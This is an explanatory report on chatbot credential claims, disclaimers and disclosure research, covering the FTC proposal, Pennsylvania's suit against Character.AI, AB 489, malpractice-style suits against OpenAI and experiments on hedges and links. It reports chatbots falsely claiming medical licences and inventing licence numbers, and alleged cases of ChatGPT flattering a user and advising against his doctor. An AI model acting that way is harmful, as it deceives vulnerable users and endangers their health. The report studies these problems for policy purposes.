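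Sayyed's argument about puffery is weaker. Experiments suggest that people give some weight to the word "expert", at least before they have seen a system fail, and the "electronic miracle" decision shows that the FTC can take a grand phrase seriously in context. But people can believe that a chatbot has an expert's knowledge without believing that its developers aimed only for accuracy. Researchers could survey people about both beliefs, and Sayyed suggests that the FTC could use its powers to gather evidence on what companies promise, what consumers expect and whether the hidden steering happens. He says the draft's main factual basis for the steering is one news report about an employee's remarks.

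Sayyed also thinks the FTC should have considered how easily customers can judge AI products. In 1983, the FTC said it would look closely before bringing a case over a product that is cheap, frequently bought and easy to evaluate, because the seller needs repeat customers. Sayyed argues that many AI services meet this description, though he accepts that some outputs are harder to evaluate. This exception is large, because people often ask a chatbot about law or medicine when they can't evaluate the answer themselves.

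### Free-speech objections

The First Amendment protects speech from government control but gives less protection to commercial speech, such as an advertisement that proposes a sale. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), three lawyers at a technology policy think tank, argue in *Comments of TechFreedom* that most chatbot answers are non-commercial speech by the developer. They compare the proposal with a 2004 petition asking the FTC to investigate Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced". The FTC's chairman declined because the agency could not have judged the slogan without judging the news.

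Szóka and colleagues conclude that the FTC "cannot police claims of accuracy or objectivity without policing accuracy and objectivity". Taken literally, this would rule out the Workado case as well, since the FTC had to consider how accurate the detector was. That case differs because a text either came from AI or did not. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF make roughly the same distinction, saying that accuracy is easy to understand for a system that classifies medical images with known diagnoses, but not for a language model's behaviour as a whole.

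Cases about books show that the FTC can challenge a credential without judging everything a product tells people. In 1967, it acted against Rodale Press, which had advertised an encyclopedia as containing the answer to any health problem. The FTC said it was challenging only the advertising, not the truth of anything in the book. Szóka and colleagues accept that a similar claim for an AI service might be deceptive. In a 2021 case over a book about type 2 diabetes, a court declined to assess whether scientific evidence supported the book's medical claims but found two misrepresentations in the advertising.

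An AI system sold as a lawyer or doctor is a harder case than a book because it gives each customer personal advice. Its seller has promised a service, which the FTC can test by comparing the system with a professional. No similar test exists for whether a chatbot gave the right account of a disputed historical event or the best advice about a marriage.

Critics also object that the proposal is selective. Sayyed notes that the FTC's examples of improper steering all involve objectives such as "equity", while a footnote exempts certain safety refusals and cybersecurity limits that also keep users from getting what they asked for. He and the three digital-rights groups argue that this leaves the proposal open to a challenge for favouring one political viewpoint. They cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where the Supreme Court ruled that the government may not try to correct what it sees as bias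 in private speech.

The same critics think the required disclosures could be unconstitutional. Courts generally allow the government to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in commercial settings, but a company might have to say that it puts ideology before accuracy even if it sincerely disagrees. Techdirt gives the example of Truthly, a chatbot that has an openly Catholic worldview and also promises to tell users the truth. The FTC might decide that the disclosure hadn't worked, even if users saw no contradiction.

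According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC would probably reply that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, not developers' editorial judgement. That reply is convincing when a company has broken a specific promise, such as that its model never favours paying advertisers, but less so when the FTC has pieced the promise together from slogans.

Comments closed on 31 July 2026. In August, CyberScoop reported that the statement was still a proposal and faced opposition from across the political spectrum. Even a final version would not have the force of law. To enforce its theory, the FTC would have to bring a case against a company, which could then challenge the theory in court.

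## What happens when a chatbot claims a licence and the company points to its disclaimer?

When a chatbot falsely claims to hold a medical licence, the company that runs it usually replies that it warned users in a disclaimer not to rely on the chatbot. Courts have given disclaimers some weight in disputes over other chatbot errors, but no court appears to have decided whether a disclaimer excuses a false claim to hold a licence. Several states have banned such claims or the service itself, which protects users even if they don't notice a warning.

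### Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI

Character.AI is a website and app where people chat with AI characters, many of them created by other users. An investigator for Pennsylvania's Department of State, which oversees professional licensing, opened a free account and searched for "psychiatry". From the many results, he picked "Emilie", a character described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

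According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), he told the character Emilie that he felt sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. It mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it said this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed to have studied at Imperial College London, practised for seven years and registered with Britain's General Medical Council. When he asked whether it was licensed in Pennsylvania, it said it was, mentioned "a stint in Philadelphia" and gave a licence number, PS306189, that is not valid for practising medicine in the state.

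A licence number is an unusually strong credential claim because anyone can check it. Even a user who never looks it up may assume that nobody would invent something so easy to disprove. That assumption is reasonable for human impostors, who risk getting caught. But a language model only produces words that are likely to come next, so a chatbot presenting itself as a psychiatrist may invent a licence number when asked, because a real psychiatrist would probably give one.

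Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, the company behind the site, on 1 May 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Gov. Josh Shapiro's administration called the suit the first enforcement action of its kind by a governor. The suit rests on the state's Medical Practice Act, which forbids anyone but a medical doctor to practise medicine or to "hold forth as authorized to practice", for example by using a doctor's title. Brown pointed out in *No AI Law, No Problem* that the suit doesn't depend on any new AI statute. The state doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed, and it is asking only for an order to stop.

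This makes the case quite different from an FTC deception case, where the disclaimers would count as part of the net impression. Under the licensing law, the main question is whether someone without a licence claimed to have one. The state's complaint doesn't mention Character.AI's disclaimers.

The company relies heavily on its disclaimers. It told CBS News that its characters are fictional and "intended for entertainment and roleplaying", and that "prominent disclaimers" in every chat warn people not to rely on the characters for professional advice, according to Hoodline (2026). It declined to comment on the lawsuit.

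Character Technologies may have other defences. Dechert, a law firm, noted that a user created Emilie, so the company could argue that it wasn't the one claiming a licence. That argument is weaker for the licence number, since the company's own model generated it during the chat. The company could also argue that Emilie, like an actor playing a doctor on television, wasn't practising medicine. But unlike Emilie, a television doctor doesn't ask viewers about their symptoms and offer to book them an assessment.

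By mid-April, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times. The character was popular, but this figure does not measure how many people asked about its licence, believed the answer or acted on its advice. Pennsylvania announced that it wanted a court order to stop the conduct immediately. As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have ruled.

### The same claim on five other sites

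Spotlight PA, a nonprofit newsroom, repeated the state's test on other popular companion and role-playing chatbots. White (2026) reported in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* that chatbots on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave false licence numbers. A Talkie character called "Dr. Jenna", which had more than 1,300 followers, gave its licence number as "12345". ChatGPT, Claude and Google Gemini did not claim to be licensed under the same circumstances.

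The test shows how easily a chatbot will produce a false licence, but it's weaker evidence that users are deceived. On some sites, the reporter had to write the description that made the chatbot a doctor. Replika's chatbot at first said that it couldn't give advice and recommended a healthcare provider. It gave a licence number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor. Someone who does that presumably knows, at least at first, that the doctor is made up, while a person who finds Dr. Jenna through a search knows less about where the character came from.

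Kindroid said that a character set up as a physician produces "plausible-sounding output that matches the role" and cannot check the medical board's register. This is probably what happened. It also means the company knows its product will invent licences when users ask for them, so it can less easily call the problem unforeseeable.

Kindroid and Replika both told Spotlight PA, in effect, that their products were not medical services. Kindroid cited its terms of service, which describe the product as "entertainment and creative exploration" and not a substitute for professional care. Microsoft used much the same wording for Copilot. That wording makes more sense for a role-playing site, where entertainment is the main use, but few people read terms of service on any site. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, told Spotlight PA that she wasn't convinced the disclaimers got through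 to users.

### Forbidding the claim

A California law against this kind of claim took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory*. The state already made it a crime for unlicensed people to use certain titles and letters that imply a health licence. The new law, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), lets licensing boards enforce those rules against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses the same words in its "advertising or functionality". It also bans wording that implies the system's advice comes from a licensed human.

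The word "functionality" covers what a chatbot writes in a conversation that no employee has seen. Each use counts as a separate violation, so a company whose character falsely claimed a licence to a thousand people could face a thousand violations. The law has no exception for companies that add a disclaimer. A company could still argue that a licence claim under a banner calling everything fiction implies nothing about the real world, and a court would have to decide.

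The law has some gaps. A chatbot that calls itself an "AI doctor" doesn't imply that a human is giving the advice, so whether it breaks the law depends on whether the older rules protect the word "doctor" in that context. The ban also covers only a "term, letter, or phrase", so an avatar in a white coat that never used a protected word might escape it, although many viewers would take it for a doctor. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) quotes a news report about lifelike AI avatars that pose as medical experts on social media.

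The same committee analysis describes an existing California law that takes the opposite approach and requires disclosure. A clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information must tell them so and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message. The rest of the message stays the same, and the notice helps only patients who see it and act on it.

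AB 489 is supposed to remove the false statement, so it can protect people who never read notices. It should also be easier to enforce than a disclosure requirement. A licensing board can check for false licence claims by asking the chatbot, as the Pennsylvania investigator did, but a regulator would have to study how patients behave to find out whether a disclosure works.

In March 2026, the Pennsylvania Senate passed a bill that would require chatbots to remind users frequently that they are not talking to a person. White reported that a House committee had not yet voted on it. A similar notice had no detectable effect in the flattery experiment, and repeating it often would probably make it easier to ignore.

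Other states have gone further than California by banning a service, not just a description of it. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. The laws in Illinois and Nevada have been in force since 2025. Illinois doesn't allow companies to provide therapy through AI without a licensed professional, and Nevada also forbids them to claim that an AI system can provide mental health care.

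A chatbot can obey AB 489 and still give the same advice. Banning the service addresses that weakness, but it also keeps good advice from people who can't get a therapist. Under a ban, people can still discuss their depression with a general-purpose chatbot that nobody calls a therapist.

### Two rulings on chatbot errors

Courts have said more about disclaimers in cases that didn't involve licences. The best-known ruling in a company's favour is *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia state court decided in May 2025. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT first said it couldn't open the link he had given it, but then produced a summary that falsely said Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost.

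The judge found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact, partly because OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong. The warnings also helped show that OpenAI hadn't been negligent. There were other reasons for the result too. Riehl worked out within about an hour and a half that the story was false, and he never published it. Walters admitted that it had done him no harm.

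The case provides little evidence about whether warnings make people careful. Riehl might have checked the story without any warning from OpenAI, because he had other material about the lawsuit to compare with the summary and knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes made things up. The court didn't need to decide what had made him doubt the output, because the legal question was how a reasonable reader would understand it.

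In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the customer did rely on the chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but the airline didn't accept applications after the trip. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

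Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal found remarkable. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on another page of its website. The chatbot had linked to that page, but the tribunal replied that customers had no reason to think one part of the website was more accurate than another, and the airline had to pay.

The two rulings are compatible. Walters was a third party suing over a statement that its only reader had disbelieved, while Moffatt was a customer who lost money by believing Air Canada's chatbot about the airline's fares. OpenAI had explicitly warned users about errors, whereas Air Canada relied on a correct page elsewhere on its website. Neither decision binds courts in other states or provinces, including those in Pennsylvania.

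A prominent warning beside Air Canada's chatbot might have led the tribunal to rule against Moffatt, because he had to show that his reliance was reasonable. He might still have overlooked the warning and relied on the chatbot, since he was arranging a trip after a death in the family and its answer was clear and specific. He would then have lost the same money and perhaps had no way to recover it.

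A disclaimer can limit a company's liability without much changing what users do. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 customers wrong advice that would cost them $600 each. A warning leads ten of them to check the advice, so the total loss falls from $60,000 to $54,000. If the courts treat the warning as a complete defence, the company pays nothing instead of $60,000. The warning reduces the harm by a tenth but removes the company's financial reason to fix the chatbot.

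### Suits over ChatGPT's medical advice

A chatbot can also act like a doctor without claiming to be one, and several people sued OpenAI on that basis in 2026. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington state, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, instructed him on doses, and reassured him when he decided not to follow his doctor's instructions.

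Al Bayan's *«تشات جي بي تي» متهم بمزاولة الطب دون ترخيص* (2026), an Arabic summary of the CBS report, gives more of the allegations. Rosenthal had been diagnosed with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and had suffered from depression and symptoms linked to bipolar disorder. In 2025 he spent several weeks in psychiatric care, which began voluntarily and ended in compulsory commitment. He says ChatGPT's constant praise and encouragement made his condition worse, and that it continued to give him medical guidance after he left hospital. He argues that it should have refused to advise him and referred him to a professional. OpenAI could reply that someone in a developing crisis might have ignored his doctor anyway.

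Scott Winters, a pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in July. His lawyers allege that the longer he used ChatGPT, the fewer disclaimers it gave him. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), he asked ChatGPT in October 2024 why part of his thigh went numb, and it told him to consult a healthcare provider. When he asked about a prostate test in February 2025, it interpreted the result without sending him to a doctor and offered to help with a treatment plan.

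They say ChatGPT later told him to stay in his recliner and to treat his dizzy spells as serious only after eight to ten more episodes. When he asked about tenderness in his groin, it told him this was "not something dangerous". Hours later, on 13 July 2025, he nearly died from blood clots in his lungs, which his doctors thought his immobility had probably caused.

The pattern fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that newer models give fewer medical disclaimers, but it comes from a few conversations that his lawyers selected, and the questions differed. Also, ChatGPT gave him a referral in October, not a disclaimer.

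OpenAI's spokesperson replied that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care, according to MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him* (2026). The pastor's lawyers counter that OpenAI encourages people to use it for health questions. In January 2026 the company launched ChatGPT Health, meant to "support, not replace, medical care". The words "not replace" serve as a disclaimer, but "support" is vague enough to include interpreting a blood test.

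Winters wants damages and a halt to ChatGPT Health until independent auditors find it safe, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*. Citing Futurism, The Next Web called this the first known suit to argue that a general-purpose chatbot should be liable for bad medical advice, but at least one similar suit came earlier. In May, a college student's family sued OpenAI over an overdose that they say followed ChatGPT's advice on mixing substances (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, 2026). In another case, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

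Laws like AB 489 may not help these plaintiffs much. According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*, one of the eight claims in Winters's suit is under California's recent law on AI in health care. If that law is AB 489, it took effect more than five months after he fell ill. And the main accusation is that ChatGPT practised medicine, not that it pretended to have a licence. To accept that accusation, a court would have to decide when an answer about someone's symptoms becomes treatment rather than information. Telling one man to stay in his recliner is much closer to treatment than a book on dizziness, which is clearly information.

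### Are disclaimers fair notice?

Companies have a reasonable case for disclaimers. They can't check millions of answers before users read them, and any chatbot that is useful for medical questions will sometimes be wrong. If companies had to pay for every error despite having warned people, some would stop answering medical questions, and people who can't afford a doctor would lose the most. Adults routinely accept risks they have been warned about. On a role-playing site, the user has often asked for the fiction, and banning characters from ever claiming a licence could spoil a harmless hospital drama.

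Opponents object that a disclaimer isn't fair notice if the company has good reason to think users will miss it or act against it. Experiments suggest that warnings change behaviour only a little even when people see them. A lawyer for Winters made a version of this objection in a press release, saying that OpenAI promotes ChatGPT as a reliable source of medical guidance while taking none of a doctor's responsibility (Tech Justice Law). On this view, the company encourages people to rely on the product in order to sell subscriptions and, if they sue, argues that they shouldn't have relied on it.

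A disclaimer is a much more convincing defence for ordinary mistakes than for false licences. A warning that a chatbot may get a dose wrong describes a problem that nobody yet knows how to eliminate. But false licence claims are avoidable, since ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini didn't make them in Spotlight PA's test. A company that leaves such a claim in place with a warning protects users less than it could by removing the claim.

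The disclaimers on Replika, Kindroid and similar sites leave users to verify what the chatbots tell them, and a false claim to a licence also defeats that checking. A user who asks "Are you licensed in Pennsylvania?" is trying to check, and is probably more careful than most. If the chatbot answers with a false licence number, she has more reason to trust it than if she hadn't asked.

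## What would a disclosure that works have to do?

To work, a disclosure has to make people reject more of an AI system's wrong answers without making them reject many more of its right ones. Lowering reliance on right and wrong answers alike can do harm, as a short calculation shows. Suppose the system is right with probability p and the user, answering alone, is right with probability q. She follows the system on the same share r of questions whether it is right or wrong.

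Accuracy = rp + (1 − r)q

If an AI system is right 90% of the time and a user alone is right 60% of the time, a user who follows the system on 80% of questions gets 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 84% right. A blanket warning that cuts her reliance to 60% of questions lowers her accuracy to 78%.

Now suppose that, with a disclosure, she follows 85% of the system's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. When the system is right, she is right 94% of the time (0.85 + 0.15 × 0.6). When it is wrong, she has to reject its answer and then find the right one herself, which she does 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.6). Overall, she is right about 89% of the time (0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.42).

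She still follows 79.5% of the answers, almost the same share as before the disclosure, so the improvement doesn't show in her overall reliance. But she does slightly worse than someone who copies every answer, who would be right 90% of the time. To beat that, she would have to follow more than 88% of the right answers while still following only 30% of the wrong ones.

The formula assumes that her decision to follow the system is independent of who is right. The 89% figure also depends on her being as likely to be right on questions the system gets wrong as on any others. Questions that an AI system gets wrong are often hard for people too. If she answered only 20% of those questions correctly but still averaged 60% overall, her accuracy with the same disclosure would be about 87%.

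A blanket warning helps when the system is right less often than the user. If the system is right half the time and the user is right 70% of the time, cutting her reliance from 80% to 60% raises her accuracy from 54% to 58%. Experiments in which half the advice is wrong can therefore make a blanket warning look better than it would be with a more accurate system.

### Answers that express doubt

A chatbot can express doubt about a particular answer, unlike the fixed line beside the text box. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested the effect of such doubt on 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the web, and three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023 and chosen them so that half were wrong. One group saw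 the answers without hedges. For another, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and for the third, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

First-person hedges lowered agreement with the system from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects, which could be due to chance. The table splits the results by whether the system was right.

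| | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 points |
| First-person hedges | 90.2% | 52.2% | 38.0 points |
| Impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 59.9% | 28.8 points |
| No AI (answers that happened to match) | 77.9% | 35.3% | 42.6 points |

This is the selectivity a disclosure needs, although the split was an exploratory analysis. It is also puzzling, because the researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no clue that an answer was wrong. Most likely, the hedges reminded people to check. People in the first-person group reported searching the web themselves for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. Ordinary disclaimers also seem to work best when people can check the advice.

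Random hedges would make users less accurate if the system were usually right. On questions where the system was right, people answered correctly 83.1% of the time with an impersonal hedge and 94.8% without one. On questions where it was wrong, the hedge raised their accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0%. If the system had been right nine times in ten and people had reacted the same way, an impersonal hedge would have lowered their chance of a correct answer by about nine percentage points, and a first-person hedge by about two.

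So the hedges have to fall mostly on wrong answers. Suppose a system that is right 90% of the time hedges on 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, it hedges on 15, and nine of those are right. A user who copies the other 85 answers and uses her own judgement on the hedged ones, where she is right 60% of the time, gets 81 + 9 = 90 right, the same as if she had copied everything. Hedging improves her accuracy only if she is right more often than the system on the hedged answers. If she could look those 15 up and get 90% of them right, her total would rise to 94 or 95.

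Kim and colleagues cite studies from 2022 and 2023 in which language models' expressions of confidence and doubt matched their accuracy poorly. Today's models may do better, but a company would have to test this in its own product before using expressions of doubt to warn users.

The first-person hedges also lowered people's average willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, and one participant called the answers "very non-committal". A company that hedges honestly could therefore lose customers to one that doesn't. Participants' beliefs about how trustworthy the system was hardly changed (3.90 to 3.86), so a survey of those beliefs would not have shown the improvement in their answers.

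### Sources and visible contradictions

A link gives the user something to check an answer against. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The answers came from Theta, the fictional model that Chen and colleagues also used, and half were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

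When answers came without an explanation, adding links lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with right ones from 67.2% to 73.4%. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. People agreed with wrong answers so often partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.

The best format depends on how accurate the model is. The first two columns of figures below come from the experiment. The others are calculated from them for a model that is right 50% or 90% of the time, assuming people would react to it the same way.

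| Answer came with | User's accuracy when Theta was right | User's accuracy when Theta was wrong | Overall, model right 50% | Overall, model right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

People do best with links alone when the model is weaker. When the model is better, they do best with links and an explanation, because they reject fewer right answers.

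Chatbots normally explain their answers, so a disclosure that uses links should be judged by what the links add to an explanation. With the better model, they raised accuracy by about two percentage points. People also spent an average of about 14 seconds longer on answers with links, given that model's mix of right and wrong answers. That is roughly eleven more minutes for each additional correct answer, which is worthwhile for a drug dose but not for a trivia question.

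Kim and colleagues found that most people, 189 of the 308, never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got 37.0% of the questions right, compared with 24.2% for people who saw links but didn't open them. Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. They still accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

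Links also work partly as a credential. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, links raised people's confidence in their own final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. Some participants said the presence of links made an answer more credible. The researchers suspect that fake or broken links could make a response look trustworthy without helping anyone check it, but they didn't test that.

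A contradiction inside an answer is a cue that users can spot without leaving the page. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong responses when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

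Kim and colleagues suggest using software to find and highlight such contradictions. In their materials, no explanation for a right answer contained one, so highlighting would have flagged only wrong answers. But in Chen and colleagues' experiment, contradictions did not indicate which answers were wrong. A company would need to know which of these cases its own product more closely resembled.

### Putting the evidence on the same page

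People are more likely to read evidence if they don't have to leave the page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, participants chose between using the verdict and doing more research. They could open two evidence documents by clicking boxes beside the verdict. Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened neither.

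Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, a gap of 38 points. The evidence may explain much of that gap, but every group had it, so the experiment can't show what people would have done without it. The system also showed its certainty as a percentage, and people used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones. Rejecting a verdict was also easy, because people could choose "do more research" without doing any.

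Warren and colleagues expected that explaining why the system was uncertain would reduce over-reliance further. These explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the verdicts, and some participants found them confusing. People also seem to have used explanations of either kind in place of reading some of the evidence. About 83% of people without an explanation opened all the evidence, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one.

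### Making users answer first

A product can also hold back its advice until the user has committed to an answer. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a design that interrupts automatic acceptance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces such designs to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" make people stop and think.

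Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in a 2021 experiment. Their designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews research in which forcing designs worked more reliably than explanations when people made a single decision. It also describes a 373-person experiment on the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, where three such designs failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions studies in which forcing designs may have made over-reliance worse, and links this to "alert fatigue" among physicians.

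In the LSAT experiment by Bo and colleagues, everyone answered before seeing any advice, yet people given plain advice still switched to more than half of the wrong answers that contradicted their own. A first answer helps only if the user has some reason to defend it. Someone who knows nothing about drug interactions would type a guess and then replace it with the chatbot's answer.

*AI Watchdog* also cites five studies, with a total of 731 people, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Links to a clear source can meet that condition, but having users answer before they see the AI's advice can't, because they have to solve the problem themselves.

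Such designs therefore suit workplaces better than consumer chatbots. A hospital can require a radiologist to read a scan before she sees the software's opinion, but a person who wants to know whether a rash is serious can open a competing product that answers at once.

### One warning for very different products

Chatbots' answers about voting show how little users learn from a general warning. McQue (2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*) reported for NPR just before the US midterms that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong. The report's error rates came from the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, whose founder published them in October (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*).

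Across seven AI products, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. The warning "can make mistakes" is true of all three, so it would not have helped a voter choose between them or decide how carefully to check their answers.

Suppose a voter would get 80% of these questions right by herself, and a warning cuts her reliance from 80% to 60%. The warning lowers her accuracy by two percentage points if she uses ChatGPT and raises it by almost three if she uses Claude. This calculation treats every answer with an error as useless, which is too harsh, since only 5.9% of the answers had errors that could make someone miss a deadline or skip a required step.

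Anthropic objected that the nonprofit did part of its research through a programming interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it compared those answers with Claude's answers on the web and found them similar, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

Performance also varied by language. Gardner reports that 32% of voting questions in Spanish produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. If a disclosure gave only an average for the whole product, people asking in Spanish would not see this difference.

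A more useful notice would give the error rate for voting questions and send people to their state election office to confirm any date. Looking up a deadline on an official site is quick. The notice would appear only with answers about voting, so users should be slower to start ignoring it. But the error rate can soon go out of date. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers, so October's figure of one in four may already be wrong. A company would have to date the figure and repeat the test whenever it changed the model.

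### The EU's duty to declare accuracy

The European Union will require something similar for certain products. Articles 13 and 15 of its AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people for credit. In the instructions for use, the provider must declare how accurate the system is and how that accuracy was measured. It must also describe known circumstances that could affect the accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people.

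This duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The duty will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into other products, according to the trade association Leaseurope. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include the accuracy duty.

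The duty should help the organisations that buy these systems. An employer, for example, could compare two screening tools, and a provider with a poor figure would have a reason to improve its product, the kind of pressure Craswell had in mind. But the Act doesn't prescribe one measure of accuracy for all systems, and systems will be hard to compare if their providers choose different measures. The format of a reliability figure also affects how well people use it.

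The instructions go to the employer or bank that uses the system, so the applicant may never see them. General-purpose chatbots mostly fall outside the high-risk categories, so someone who asks one about a rash would get no accuracy figure under these articles. Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the output, but it doesn't require providers to measure how often those people follow wrong advice.

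### How to test a disclosure

A company can justify removing a false licence claim without an experiment, and several states have banned such claims. The effects of notices, hedges and links are hard to predict from the wording, so these need to be tested. Kim and colleagues advise companies to test such language with users before release, and advise regulators to avoid blanket requirements until there is more research.

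Researchers should test the disclosure alongside the claim it is meant to counter. They could randomly assign people to versions of the same product with the claim alone, the disclosure alone, both or neither. For a company that advertises an "expert", the most important comparison is between the two groups that see the claim. Another group should work without the product, as in the hedging experiment, to show how well users would have done alone.

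People should then use the product for several weeks, and the result should be measured at the end. In Vance and colleagues' study, phone-app warnings that never changed worked far better at first than after three weeks, so a one-afternoon test would have made them look effective.

The advice in a test should be wrong about as often as it is in the real product. If half of it is wrong, participants learn that the system is poor and become more cautious than real customers would be. But a realistic error rate requires a large study. If a disclosure cuts how often people follow wrong advice from 50% to 40%, researchers need about 385 people per group, each of whom sees one wrong answer, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the product is wrong 5% of the time, each person has to ask about 20 questions to see one wrong answer. A study with five groups would therefore need almost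 2,000 people and about 38,500 questions.

Researchers can't ethically give patients wrong doses to see who takes them, but they can use written scenarios, as Bean and colleagues did, or correct each error before anyone acts on it. A company could also vary the disclosure at random among customers who agree to take part. Experts would grade a sample of the answers those customers received, and the company would ask the customers what they did next.

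The main outcome should be what people do, because their accounts of it can be unreliable. In the hedging experiment, people said they had based their answer on reading the linked sources 64% to 72% of the time, but they clicked a link only 31% to 35% of the time. Researchers should report results for right and wrong advice separately and plan that analysis from the start. Kim and colleagues registered most of their analyses in advance, but not the one that showed people becoming more selective.

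Finally, the company should publish the result that would count as success before it collects any data, much as Ibrahim and colleagues set a smallest worthwhile effect in advance. The accuracy calculation suggests a practical threshold. Suppose the system is right 90% of the time and users alone are right 60% of the time. Users who reject a wrong answer then have a 60% chance of being right, and users who reject a right answer have a 40% chance of being wrong. Because right answers are nine times as common, a one-point drop in the rate at which people follow right advice lowers accuracy as much as a six-point drop in the rate for wrong advice raises it. A disclosure that reduced the rate for wrong advice by 12 points would therefore pass only if it reduced the rate for right advice by less than two.

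A company could accept a worse ratio for questions where wrong advice is dangerous. For most other questions, the test gets harder to pass as AI improves. If the system were right 98% of the time, a disclosure would have to reduce how often users follow wrong advice by about 33 percentage points for every point it reduced how often they follow right advice.
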